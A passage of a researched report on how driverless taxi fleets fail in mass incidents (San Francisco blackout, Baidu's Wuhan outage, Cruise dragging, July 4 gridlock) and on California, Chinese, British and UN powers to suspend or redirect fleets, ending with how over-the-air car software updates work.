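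Waymo told Markey that it plans staffing from records of requests by city and time of day, and that if one assistance centre fails, its work passes automatically to another. These arrangements cover ordinary variation and the loss of a centre, but they don't supply extra people when all the cars in a city send requests at once. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, told Markey in its own letter that it monitors how busy its assistants are and can reduce the number of robotaxis available when the assistants have too much to do. This can limit the working fleet to what the assistants can handle, provided that the withdrawn cars can still get off the road.

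### The jammed hotline

Waymo's telephone line for emergency services jammed as well. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), written with the city's police, fire and emergency departments, reports that 911 dispatchers called the line 31 times between about 3 and 8 pm. The calls took 2 hours and 36 minutes in total, most of it on hold, and one lasted 53 minutes. The 911 centre was receiving about 40% more calls than on an average day, so it could hardly spare dispatchers to wait on hold.

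An ambulance dispatched at 5:14 pm encountered a disabled Waymo on the way. Staff called the hotline at 5:28 and called again at 5:55 to ask when a field team would come. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. At the burning substation, firefighters had to move a Waymo to make room for more crews.

At 5:32 pm the fire department sent units to another fire, near Grant Avenue in Chinatown. The city told driverless-car companies to avoid the area at 5:32 and 5:37, but a Waymo still blocked one of the fire units. A dispatcher who called at 5:43 was on hold ten minutes later. In the meantime, according to Mass Transit's *CA* (2026), Mayor Daniel Lurie had texted Waymo's chief executive about a car keeping a fire truck from a fire on Grant Avenue. Such a text can work for one car, but it is not a workable way to direct a fleet. The city had needed a text from the mayor once before, in June 2025,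 after five hotline calls had brought no effective response.

Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 pm, and complaints peaked between 6 and 8 pm. The suspension stopped new trips, but cars on the streets still had to park or return to a depot, presumably past more dark signals. Waymo directed the cars to pull over and brought them back in waves. It had begun returning some cars at about 3 pm because its own facilities had lost power.

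Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the blackout exposed an "operational management failure" and that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars had trouble. Stopping at 5 pm would probably have helped, since the ambulance had not yet set out, but many cars would still have been on the road. To clear the streets in time, Waymo would have had to suspend service in response to the power cut, hours before its cars had any trouble. A rule to do this would also take taxis away from people during a blackout, and would often be unnecessary in smaller outages.

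The city found 42 incidents with known locations involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, Waymo cars blocked the city's public transport, and one vehicle behind them was delayed by 41 minutes. SFMTA cautions that these records were made for running the services and that the cars' effect is hard to separate from that of the power cut. It thinks the count is too low because staff had more urgent work than reporting Waymos.

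### Waymo's changes and the critics' demands

Waymo first let staff mark a region as having a blackout, so that cars there need to ask less often about dark signals. An automatic alert also warns the company when such requests suddenly increase. At a city hearing on 2 March 2026, Waymo apologised and said it had improved its staffing for large incidents, trained hotline staff further and set up a way to sort urgent problems from lesser ones. It would not say how many people it had added or how long its cars had blocked traffic.

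Marking the region is probably the most useful of these measures, because it removes the cause of the queue. However, cars will more often enter dark junctions without an assistant's confirmation, so errors that an assistant would have caught can affect traffic. Waymo's 7,000 crossings are good evidence that the cars can handle these junctions, although people confirmed an unknown share of the crossings.

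The measure works for power cuts that somebody has noticed and marked. After an earthquake, cars might send requests about rubble, burst pipes or a damaged bridge, and the mobile network that carries the blackout notice might also be down. "If this had been an earthquake, it would have been a problem," Koopman said in a Reuters report carried by the Cyprus Mail. He wants regulators to demand proof that companies can handle an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University and former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants federal rules for remote operations, including backup staff for catastrophic failures. Both experts would require additional permits once a fleet passes a certain size.

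The worked example supports tying permits to fleet size, since the waiting time depends on the ratio of cars to assistants. Hector Castellanos, an Uber and Lyft driver, told Axios that driverless cars should make up no more than 5% of California's ride-hailing vehicles (*Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*, 2026). This much blunter limit would reduce the number of cars that can get stuck together, but it would also protect drivers like Castellanos from competition, and it would restrict a company with excellent emergency plans as strictly as one with none.

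San Francisco asked for emergency plans that grow with the fleet, a say for local agencies in those plans, and joint exercises to test them. It also wants data on where cars stop and for how long. Waymo had claimed confidentiality for its stoppage data in early January, then released only the totals at the end of the month. Without the details, the city cannot tell whether the 1,593 stops were mostly two-minute delays on side streets or included many long ones outside fire stations.

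Waymo argued in its filing that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue that the commission needed to address in its current rulemaking, and said it had already identified the improvements. The city replied that companies cooperate best while waiting for a permit, so planning should be compulsory. The city has the better case, because most of the delay fell on people who were not Waymo's customers and could not take their business elsewhere.

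City departments also wanted their "avoid the area" messages to go straight into Waymo's software. Waymo would not commit to this at the hearing, but California's emergency geofencing orders have since made such instructions binding. From July 2026, a state law also requires companies to let first responders reach a human operator within 30 seconds. That would end the 53-minute wait, but Patrick Rabbitt of the San Francisco Fire Department told the hearing that remote staff sometimes cannot move the car, and that firefighters then have to do it themselves.

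### At least 100 cars in Wuhan

Wuhan was the largest market for Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service. At 8:57 pm on 31 March 2026, police there began to receive reports that its cars were blocking roads, according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). The official statement did not say how many cars had stopped. The usual figure of at least 100 comes from a traffic police officer in a video published by the news outlet The Paper, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026).

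One passenger, Lu Guanggu, was on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road when the car stopped. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) reports that a trip of about 20 minutes took Lu nearly two hours. The app still showed the trip as active, and customer service did not answer. After about half an hour, an automated voice in the car said the cause was a "network issue". Lu could open the doors but stayed inside because of heavy passing traffic. Baidu offered a free ride, another free trip and two vouchers worth 20 yuan each.

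One passenger told Red Star News that the screen showed that staff would arrive within five minutes, but nobody came within ten. An operator then answered within seconds when the passenger pressed the emergency button, and the passenger got out and walked away, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). Another passenger pressed the emergency button several times, was cut off each time, and needed more than 20 calls to reach customer service, 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) reports.

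Police said nobody was hurt and passengers had got out safely. But videos cited in heise's *System failure at Baidu stops robotaxis on the street in Wuhan* show that some of the stationary cars were hit from behind.

### No published finding on the cause

In a preliminary judgement, the Wuhan police attributed the outage to a "system failure", which could mean almost anything from a crashed server to a fault in the cars. They said the investigation was continuing. On 2 April, the city's transport bureau said it would publish its findings and the corrections Baidu had to make. As of late July, neither the government nor Baidu had disclosed details of the cause. In early September, FintecDaily reported that Baidu still had not explained the fault or its remedy.

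Press accounts are more specific. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an article marking 100 days since the outage, states as fact, without naming a source, that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, triggering a minimal-risk response that parked them where they were. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University in Shanghai, also thought a communication breakdown was more likely than a failure of the driving software, because so many cars had stopped together. Analysts cited by TechNode left both possibilities open.

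A lost connection is the best available explanation. It fits the simultaneous stops, the voice message Lu heard and what an operator told another passenger. These clues are not fully independent, since the analysts may have relied on the same messages. Customer service staff may also blame "the network" before anyone has found the fault.

If the connection did fail, the fault was probably in Baidu's own systems rather than the city's mobile network, because some passengers could still reach the company from inside their cars. Lu also said that the car pulled off the main carriageway once the emergency call system responded, so apparently it could still drive and had been waiting for an instruction or a restored connection.

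The extent of the failure is also unclear. Baidu had more than 1,000 cars in Wuhan, so 100 would be about a tenth of the fleet. Perhaps most cars were parked that evening, or the fault affected only those that relied on a particular server or software version. Investigators could settle this by comparing the cars that stopped with those that kept driving.

### China's halt on new permits

The authorities acted before an explanation was published. Baidu suspended its Wuhan service on 1 April. Later that month, three government agencies, including the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, met officials from cities with driverless vehicles and called for a safety review, according to a Bloomberg report in The Star, *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). China also stopped issuing new permits, so companies could not add robotaxis to their fleets, begin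 new pilot projects or enter more cities, according to The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports*.

The halt has ended in at least some cities. The industry-wide review finished in late June, and officials had begun issuing permits again by 24 July, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026). One of the first permits went to Momenta for trials in Shenzhen. Baidu's competitors therefore lost about three months of expansion because of an outage in Baidu's fleet. A national halt makes sense if all the companies might share the weakness, but without a published cause, outsiders cannot judge whether they did or whether the review fixed it.

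Recovery in Wuhan took longer. Residents saw Apollo Go cars on the streets again from early July, some with safety drivers. In August, users could book rides in a few outlying districts, though some users found no car available. 虎嗅网's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国?* (2026) reported on 27 November that, according to local authorities, Apollo Go was road-testing cars in one district to prepare for a phased return to commercial service. It also reported that some areas had already reopened, so the status of the August rides is uncertain. Almost eight months after the outage, Baidu had not fully restored service in Wuhan, the first city where its revenue had covered the operating costs of each car.

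### When stopping is the hazard

An industrial machine is usually safest with its power off, although a balancing robot may fall over. A car stopped in a traffic lane, however, is dangerous to others. At 80 km/h, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes firmly needs roughly 75 metres to stop. Drivers coming round a bend, or following a lorry that blocks their view until it changes lanes, may not have that much room. They also have to realise that the car ahead is stationary, which is hard at night on a road where nothing is supposed to stop.

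Passengers stopped on an expressway can stay in the car and risk being hit, or get out and walk across traffic lanes. Police said the Wuhan passengers could leave safely. The passengers could open the doors, but Lu and others did not think the road was safe.

Traffic can pass one stopped taxi, but several at neighbouring junctions may also block the detour and the tow truck coming to clear them. Retrieval takes longer as the number of cars grows. If ten crews each needed half an hour per car, they would take five hours to clear 100 cars. Police can move a single car quickly, but San Francisco did not have an officer to spare for every Waymo. In Austin on 1 March 2026, a Waymo blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting, and a police officer got in and drove the car away. The whole incident lasted less than three minutes, according to Axios' *Future of Mobility* (2026).

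Engineers design the minimal risk condition for one vehicle, assuming that other cars will keep moving and that help is available. Neither assumption holds when the whole fleet stops for the same reason. The analysts cited by TechNode suspected that the designers of the "safe stop" used in Wuhan might not have considered how it would affect public traffic when many cars used it together.

Companies can reduce the number of cars that stop at once by dividing a fleet among separate servers, so that one server crash affects only some of the cars, or by installing new software on a few cars first. These measures would help with a technical fault but not with a blackout, which affects every car in the area whatever server it uses.

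### Stopping or driving on without a link

When a driverless car loses contact with its company, it can stop in its lane, look for a safer place nearby or continue its journey. Continuing avoids the hazards of a stationary car, but nobody outside can then stop the car, send it away from a fire or correct a mistake. Driving on could be much more dangerous after an attack or a fault in the car's own electronics than after a server crash, which may leave the car itself unaffected. The car can't tell which of these happened from the lost connection alone.

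Most companies' cars stop when the link fails, but not necessarily at once. Waymo's can keep driving to find an appropriate place to pull over, and Zoox says its system can operate fully without contact with its assistants. Cummings makes the same point with military drones, which may fly to a safe area or land by themselves when they lose contact.

A draft of a mandatory Chinese standard, completed on 16 June 2026, similarly requires an automated driving system to handle the situation with its onboard equipment when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails, according to 凤凰网. If a lost connection did cause the Wuhan outage, this rule would address it directly. In principle, a simple test would be to cut the link to a moving car on an elevated road and see where it stops. Regulators would have to repeat the test with many cars at once, because the first car to arrive may take the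 only space on the hard shoulder.

The rule about lost links did not help in San Francisco, where the cars still had a connection and were waiting for a person to respond. They needed a limit on how long to wait. Aurora's driverless trucks have such a safeguard. Interiano wrote that if a remote specialist does not respond for any reason, the truck carries out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. A city junction has no hard shoulder, so a robotaxi would have to treat the junction as a four-way stop and cross carefully, or turn into a side street and park. Either would have cleared the junction without a human response.

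More assistants would have shortened the wait in San Francisco, but they could have done little for the Wuhan cars if Baidu's connection to them was down. The operator's phone lines in each city were also overwhelmed or unresponsive. A car therefore needs to be able to leave a traffic lane safely on its own, without instructions. Once it is parked out of the way, an hour's delay is mostly a nuisance to the passenger.

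## California's power to suspend or redirect a driverless fleet

Pulling out of a traffic lane usually makes a stopped car safer, but it can injure someone if the software is wrong about why the car stopped. On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over.

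Three weeks later California suspended Cruise's permission to run driverless cars. The state has since added narrower powers. Regulators can restrict part of a service, police can cite the company, and emergency officials can order driverless cars out of an area. These powers all rely on the company to control its cars, except for a manual override on the car itself.

### Why the Cruise car moved again

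In its recall report to NHTSA in November 2023, Cruise blamed its collision detection software, which had misclassified the impact as a hit on the side of the car. Cruise had programmed its cars to move out of traffic after some collisions. That makes sense after a scrape between two vehicles when nobody is lying in the road, but here the car should have stayed where it was.

Nobody outside the car could have prevented the dragging. Even at 5 mph, a car covers 20 feet in under three seconds, and a remote assistant would have had to see the pedestrian, understand the danger and send a command in that time. The safeguard had to be built into the car, such as a rule that a car which may have hit a person stays still until a human has checked. Such a rule would leave some cars blocking a lane after harmless bumps, which seems an acceptable tradeoff.

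The state could act only on the information it had. The Christian Science Monitor's *A robotaxi, a collision, and the bumpy road to an AI future* reports that the DMV accused Cruise of failing to disclose the dragging, and that Cruise denied this. According to the California State Assembly paper, the accusation was that Cruise had paused the video before the dragging. In a November 2024 agreement with federal prosecutors, Cruise admitted filing a false report with NHTSA that left out the dragging, and agreed to pay $500,000.

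Cruise's driverless cars stayed on the road, presumably with the same flaw, for the 22 days between the crash and the suspension. With a fuller account on the first day, the DMV might not have ordered an immediate suspension, but it would have known that the car itself had caused some of the injuries.

The suspension barred Cruise's driverless cars from California's roads but still allowed tests with a safety driver, and it did not apply in other states. Cruise then paused driverless operations across the country. Two weeks after the suspension, it filed a recall covering 950 cars. Of the three measures, only the recall changed the software. Cruise had already updated its supervised test cars and committed to updating the others before they drove without a safety driver again. The driverless taxi service never resumed, so the repair was never tested in the conditions that had exposed the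 fault. General Motors stopped funding the service in late 2024.

### From suspension to targeted restrictions

Cruise's cars had already blocked emergency responders and frozen at junctions that August, and one had collided with a fire engine. The DMV's only formal power was to suspend or revoke the permit, which it considered too drastic, so it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet voluntarily. Cruise could have refused, though the possibility of suspension gave it good reason to agree.

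The rules adopted on 28 April 2026 let the DMV itself restrict a company's driverless fleet. California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the text of the rules for commercial services, normally requires 30 days' written notice before a restriction takes effect. If the DMV finds an "imminent hazard", the restriction takes effect at once, as Waymo's freeway ban did in November. The company can request a hearing, which must follow within 21 days, but the restriction stays in force in the meantime. To have it lifted, the company submits data describing how it has dealt with the problem. The rules set no failure rate or number of test miles that would be sufficient.

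The DMV can also immediately suspend vehicles under an open federal recall of their driving system. Waymo's November recall over closed freeway lanes had no software remedy yet, so it appears to have given the DMV grounds to suspend every driverless Waymo in California. The DMV limited its action to freeways, where the danger was. Under the old rules, it would have had to choose between suspending the whole service and making an informal deal with Waymo.

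The rules also let the DMV demand video, a full description of an incident and the software version the car was running. The software version would help establish whether a repair has failed. But California's required data recorder only has to preserve the 30 seconds before a collision. Cruise's car dragged the pedestrian after the collision, so a recording that met the minimum could have ended before the dragging. The DMV may ask for more data if the company has kept it.

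### Citations and the people who answer

Since 1 July 2026, a police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance". After a traffic stop, the officer leaves the notice where the car's registration papers are kept, and the company has 72 hours to send it to the DMV, or 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. The Assembly paper notes that the police need not send the DMV a copy in these cases, so the regulator again depends on the company to report itself. For violations without a traffic stop, the officer does send the DMV a copy.

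A notice carries no set fine or penalty points. California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1777* (2024), the law that authorizes the notices and the emergency powers, states that a notice creates no presumption that the car is unsafe. This is reasonable for one illegal turn, since a fleet that drives millions of miles will receive some notices, but fifty notices for the same manoeuvre would be good evidence of a fault because the cars share their software. San Francisco's agencies wanted the DMV to receive citations from speed and red-light cameras, but the adopted rules cover only violations an officer observes.

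Remote assistants must now be trained and certified for their tasks, hold a driving licence, and be able to immobilise a car and follow first responders' instructions. The licence may be foreign, which matters because some of Waymo's remote staff work in the Philippines, according to *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* (Zhou, 2026). SFMTA (2025) objected in its comments on the draft that the DMV had set no ratio of remote drivers to vehicles and no limit on signal delay. The Assembly's summary of the final rules mentions neither, though a staffing ratio would have been an obvious addition after the December blackout.

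The law requires a human to answer emergency officials within 30 seconds, both on a dedicated telephone line and through a voice device on the car. The person who answers must know the car's situation and be able to immobilise it, move it as directed or let the official move it. The law sets no time limit for moving the car. SFMTA had asked for data showing how often companies meet the 30-second limit and for a backup for the link that responders use. The adopted rules require a redundant network between the company and the car but add no such requirement for the responders' line. The company certifies that it meets the 30-second limit.

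### What must happen within two minutes

Under California law, a company that receives an emergency geofencing order must "issue direction to its fleet to leave or avoid the area identified" within two minutes. The DMV's rules use nearly the same words. Neither text sets a deadline for the cars to finish leaving, though some press accounts say they must be out of the area within the two minutes.

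The confusion probably comes from the DMV's press release, reprinted in Sierra Daily News' *California Adopts Nations Most Comprehensive Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*. It describes a duty "to direct their fleets to leave the identified areas within two minutes", which could mean two minutes to send the instruction or two minutes to leave. The deadline applies to the instruction, so a company that sends it after 90 seconds has complied with the deadline even if its cars take an hour to leave. The DMV could still penalise the company for the delay because, according to the release, any car already inside the zone must exit, and violations may lead to restrictions or suspension.

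According to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, commenters thought the draft definition of an avoidance area went beyond the law, and the department changed it to say that the company "must issue direction". A strict deadline for clearing the area would have been hard to defend, since no company controls the traffic around its cars. The DMV could still have required companies to report how long each car took to leave, which would have shown whether the orders work.

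### An order's route to the street

Dispatchers, police officers and first responders can send an order by any common means of communication. They can identify the place by address, junction or coordinates, and must say how long the order will last. The DMV's draft would have kept each order in force until the agency that issued it cleared it, but San Francisco objected that this would burden dispatchers during an emergency. Under the final rules, an order expires automatically unless an official extends it.

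When an agency gives notice that it wants to use the system, the company has 30 business days, about six weeks, to supply the necessary information. An agency that waits until a wildfire to give notice may therefore be unable to send an order in time.

After receiving the order, the company has to turn a description such as "Grant and Vallejo" into an area on its map. Cars will still drive into the firefighters' way if the area is too small, and cars several streets away will have to find a way out through the same traffic if it is too large. The two minutes begin when the company receives the order, so time an official spends on hold beforehand may not count.

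An order to suspend or redirect a fleet has to reach the cars. In August 2023, ten Cruise taxis stopped at a junction in San Francisco's North Beach and blocked two one-way streets. Cruise told the Monitor that heavy phone use at a music festival had limited wireless bandwidth and delayed its remote operators. A crowd can therefore make an order necessary and also disrupt the wireless connection needed to send it.

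A car that receives the instruction still has to find a route, and police may have closed its usual road or a fire hose may lie across it. Sam Gebler, president of the city's firefighters' union, said in KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026) that one confused car at the head of a line of driverless cars can turn all those behind it into "paperweights". An evacuation order may create such a line by sending many cars towards the same exit.

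Finally, the route has to be passable. A car 500 metres inside a zone can leave in a minute at 30 km/h, but in heavy traffic the same distance can take hours. San Francisco had traffic that heavy three days after the law came into force.

### San Francisco on 4 July 2026

After more than 100,000 people watched July Fourth fireworks over the Golden Gate Bridge, Waymo cars got stuck in traffic in and around the Presidio, a large park beside the bridge. Some drove away once the roads cleared. Others ran out of charge while idling and needed a tow, Waymo told KQED (*SF Supervisor to Launch Inquiry on Waymo's July Fourth Traffic Meltdown*, 2026). The tow trucks got stuck in the same traffic, and some removals took three to four hours, according to CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations*. City shuttle buses were also trapped, but nobody reported an injury.

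The published counts differ because they cover different things. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) gives "dozens" for the Presidio as a whole. A KQED photo caption puts more than 30 in one parking area, and eyewitnesses quoted by Underscore SF saw at least 20 in a single line. The last two groups may overlap. The Next Web's *Waymo's robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4* (2026) reports a smaller number, "several", with flat batteries. Waymo spoke of disruption to "several" vehicles and would not say how many had trouble or how many its staff had to move. Thirty stuck cars is therefore a fair minimum, but the total is unknown.

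Waymo's official figure may be much lower. Companies must now report "immobilizations" to the DMV each quarter, starting with the quarter that included 4 July. The definition covers a stop in an active traffic lane that ends only when someone retrieves the car or a human drives it. It excludes the cars in the parking area and those that waited in a lane for two hours and then drove off on their own.

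There is no evidence that anyone issued an emergency geofencing order that evening, so there is no basis for calling it the first failure of one. News reports and the published extracts from Mayor Daniel Lurie's letter to the state's transportation secretary do not mention such an order. CBS News mentions "a geofence intended to manage traffic", which sounds like a boundary agreed in advance. Lautier, in *Des robotaxis Waymo à court de batterie bloquent San Francisco*, likewise writes that Waymo had reduced its service near the waterfront.

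The emergency power may not have been available. If the city had given notice on 1 July, the day the law took effect, Waymo could have taken until mid-August to supply the details, although the two may have set up a channel earlier. The law also defines an emergency as a "sudden, unexpected occurrence" that requires immediate action. A fireworks show announced weeks ahead does not meet that definition. Gridlock that delays ambulances might, but by then an order would have come too late to help much.

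Stella Lochman boarded a bus near Fort Mason, east of the Presidio, and told KQED that it moved less than one block in 45 minutes. If blocks are about 120 metres long, a car 500 metres inside a zone would have needed at least three hours to get out at that speed. Waymo could have complied fully with the law by issuing its instruction within two minutes, and its cars would still have stayed where they were until their batteries ran down. An order would have been useful only if it had gone out before the crowd left, while the roads still had room.

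The evening did test another part of the law, which requires companies to give police and firefighters access to any override that lets someone on the spot move the car. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) quotes Lurie as writing that "reports indicated that public safety manual overrides did not work as designed". If that is correct, it is more worrying than the jam, since the override is meant for when everything else has failed. The published extracts don't explain what went wrong. The override may have been faulty, the officers may not have known how to use it, or the cars may have had no power left.

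Waymo was one of several causes of the gridlock. Viktoriya Wise, who directs SFMTA's streets division, said the transport system "simply could not handle the volume of people". Lochman saw human drivers ignore traffic laws, and a car sideswiped her bus. Barmann (2026), in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*, reports that Uber, a competitor, sent the city a letter blaming Waymo for many of the obstructions. Waymo pointed to unplanned road closures. The evidence best fits city supervisor Bilal Mahmood's description of the cars as "compounding an already congested traffic situation".

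### Keeping cars out beforehand

The city took a simpler approach in October, when Fleet Week brought an air show to the same waterfront. Waymo and Zoox were not to operate in a large area, including the whole Presidio, from 10 am to 6 pm on three days. Human-driven taxis, Ubers and Lyfts could still enter, according to CBS News' *San Francisco cracks down on where robotaxis can go during Fleet Week*. KQED's *Thinking of Taking Waymo to Fleet Week?* reports that this was the first time the city had set such a boundary for Fleet Week, though it commonly does so for other large events.

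Setting a boundary in advance avoids most of the ways an emergency order can fail. The company has days to draw the map, and no cars have to be removed from the area because they never enter it. But the state regulates driverless cars, the city has little authority over them, and an air show is not an emergency, so the arrangement presumably depended on the companies' cooperation. They had good reason to cooperate after July, but a company could refuse next year.

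Keeping the cars out also makes it harder for people to get around. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies transport technology, told ABC7 San Francisco that restrictions during major events can work for a while but are not a permanent solution, since a janitor or an emergency room technician still has to get to work. This objection is weaker while taxis with human drivers can enter the area than it would be in a city where driverless cars had replaced them.

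Lurie wanted companies to clear disabled cars from traffic lanes, adapt their routes during an emergency, share live data with the city and prove in tests that they can handle large events. He did not ask the state for a ban. The tests would address the weakness of the present rules, under which a company certifies that it can respond and the city learns whether it can only during an actual event.

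That month, NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, also wrote to the developers that emergency scenes are not rare "edge cases" and gave them until the end of July to explain how they would stop obstructing responders. Axios noted that it was unclear how the agency would punish a company that failed to do so. According to KQED's *'Waymo' Coordination Needed* (2026), a bill from Representative Kevin Mullin would extend emergency geofencing and a 24-hour hotline to the whole country and have NHTSA write national emergency standards.

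### British and UN powers

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a company responsible for each approved self-driving vehicle. Ministers can vary, suspend or withdraw an approval, and can fine a company or order it to correct a fault. The Act also makes it a crime for a company to give false safety information or withhold it, which directly addresses the problem in the Cruise case. A driverless service that resembles a taxi needs the consent of the local taxi licensing authority, so a British city has a say that San Francisco lacks. Much of this is not yet in use. In June 2025 the government announced that pilot services could begin in spring 2026 and that the full Act would take effect in the second half of 2027.

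The UN regulations on automated driving systems, adopted in June 2026, give authorities less direct control over vehicles than California's rules do. The United States is not a party to the treaty behind them. Under that treaty, new regulations bind participating countries about six months after formal notification, so these could take effect around the start of 2027 at the earliest. When one country's authority approves a type of vehicle, the others accept the approval. If a country finds that nonconforming vehicles pose a serious safety risk, it can prohibit their sale and use until the manufacturer corrects the problem. This could keep a dangerous model off the road, but it would not let a fire chief clear vehicles from a street.

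### Commanding a company and commanding a car

Ordering a company to stop or redirect its cars works well when there is time. California's suspension kept Cruise's driverless cars off the road permanently, and the state didn't need to understand the software or send anyone to stop a car. Cruise had the technical means to obey and a strong reason to, because it wanted its permit back. An order is less effective in the first minutes of a fire, when it depends on the company's staff, its network and whether the road ahead of each car is clear.

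After the blackout, San Francisco's departments wanted a direct link to the cars' software. This would remove the wait for someone at the company to read a message and draw a map, but it would also remove a check on the orders. Thousands of dispatchers, officers and firefighters can issue these orders, and an impostor with direct access could empty a district of driverless cars or send them all down one street. California already requires protection against "false vehicle control commands". A reasonable compromise, which the law permits but doesn't require, is for the company's computers to verify the sender and pass the order on automatically while its staff watch for mistakes.

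Cars could also receive warnings that leave the decision to their own software. Haas Alert, a Chicago company, sends drivers digital alerts about approaching emergency vehicles and wants robotaxis to use them as well. More than 5,000 US agencies have installed its system. Its strategy chief, Brock Aun, told Axios that driverless-car companies are reluctant to rely on cloud services and prefer onboard sensors. Aun has a commercial interest in the alerts, but he is right that a car relying on its own sensors may detect an emergency only when it arrives. A warning helps the car stay away, but it gives officials no power over a car that doesn't respond.

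The most direct way for an officer to take control of a driverless car is to get in and drive it away. This requires no hotline or data link, but it takes one person for each car, a working override and a charged battery. On 4 July, Waymo was in close contact with the city's emergency operations centre, according to Gazetteer SF, and Lautier writes that the company had a representative there. Even with this close access to the company, some of its cars waited hours for a tow truck.

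## Software updates to privately owned cars

Waymo owns every car in its fleet, so it can update them all within two weeks and send a technician to any that fail. A carmaker gives up most of that control when it sells a car. It can offer an update, but the owner often has to approve the installation and has to keep the car somewhere with a signal.

The update problems at Tesla, Jeep and Rivian involved driver assistance or ordinary vehicle software. Driverless cars receive updates in much the same way, so they can have the same delivery failures. But the Tesla, Jeep and Rivian cars all had a driver who could try to steer to the side of the road when the software failed.

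### How an update reaches a car

A modern car contains many small computers, called electronic control units, which run parts such as the brakes, battery and screens. The most advanced cars may have more than 100, according to *The Rise of the Software-Defined Vehicle* (Liotou, Tzelalidou and Christodoulou, 2026). A change to one unit can affect the others. *Patchlings* (Liu, Kulandaivel and colleagues, 2026) reports that software problems accounted for 46% of US vehicle recalls in 2024.

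A careful update goes through eight steps, which guard against different failures.

1. Build and test. Engineers assemble the new version and run it in simulation, on test benches and in test cars. This catches the faults they thought to look for. For safety-critical units, it often takes months.

2. Digital signature. The manufacturer uses a secret key to compute a code from the finished file. The car checks this code with a matching public key and rejects a file that someone has altered or forged. A harmful update from the manufacturer itself passes this check.

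3. Staged release. The manufacturer sends the update to a small group of cars, watches for trouble and then widens the group. This limits how many cars receive a bad version.

4. Download. The car collects the file while the old software keeps running, and checks that the file is complete. A dropped connection then causes only a delay.

5. Installation in a spare partition. A partition is a separate section of memory. The car writes the new version there and leaves the old one intact, so a power failure halfway through does not destroy the working copy.

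6. Restart. The parked car switches to the new version. Nobody is relying on the brakes or steering at that moment, and related control units can change over together.

7. Health check. The car tests whether the new software starts, whether the control units can communicate and whether the sensors respond. This catches versions that fail immediately.

8. Rollback. If the check fails or never finishes, a small separate program called a bootloader starts the old version again. The car remains usable as long as the bootloader and the old copy are undamaged.

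Many control units have no spare partition. Liu and colleagues explain that a conventional update erases the unit's memory and rewrites it, so an interruption can leave the unit unusable, or "bricked". Spare partitions can add significantly to the hardware cost and do not remove every risk. This is one reason over-the-air updates still cannot reach every unit in a car.

Staged release is the main protection against faults that appear only on the road, but it needs enough cars and enough time. If a fault appears with probability *p* on each day a car is in use, the chance of seeing it at least once in *N* car-days is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. For a fault that appears on average once in 10,000 car-days, a first group of 1,000 cars watched for three days has about a 26% chance of revealing it. With 10,000 cars watched for the same three days, the chance is about 95%. Even then, the fault may produce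 only one report among many complaints, and someone has to recognise it as a sign of a bad update.

Liu and colleagues propose a faster repair that leaves most of the program unchanged. Engineers put placeholders in the original software. When the program reaches one, a dispatcher checks whether a patch exists for that place and that task, and runs it if so. The car adds each patch to reserved memory without overwriting earlier ones, so a power cut can damage only a small area. On a test board, running a patch added less than four microseconds. Limiting what a patch can affect should also shorten testing. The method suits a faulty rule in ordinary code. In learned software, such a patch could add a check or switch a function off, but it could hardly correct behaviour that depends on millions of parameters.

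### Tesla's Autopilot recall

Tesla's Autopilot combines cruise control, which adjusts speed to the traffic, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. The driver must supervise both. NHTSA had identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a role. After meetings with the agency, Tesla filed a recall on 12 December 2023 for about two million US cars, saying that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". Electrek (2024) reports that Tesla disagreed with the agency's findings but agreed to add warnings.

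NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists five changes to Tesla's Autopilot. Tesla made the warnings larger and moved them higher on the screen in two models. It increased driver monitoring just after Autopilot starts and tightened the attention requirements near traffic lights and stop signs off the highway. Drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings would lose Autopilot for a week. Tesla also added an option to start Autopilot with one pull of the control stalk instead of two.

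The single-pull option was meant to reduce confusion about what the car is doing. A driver who nudges the steering wheel can accidentally switch off Autosteer while the cruise control stays on. The car then keeps its speed, and the driver may believe it is still steering. With the new option, the nudge switches off both, and the car slows noticeably.

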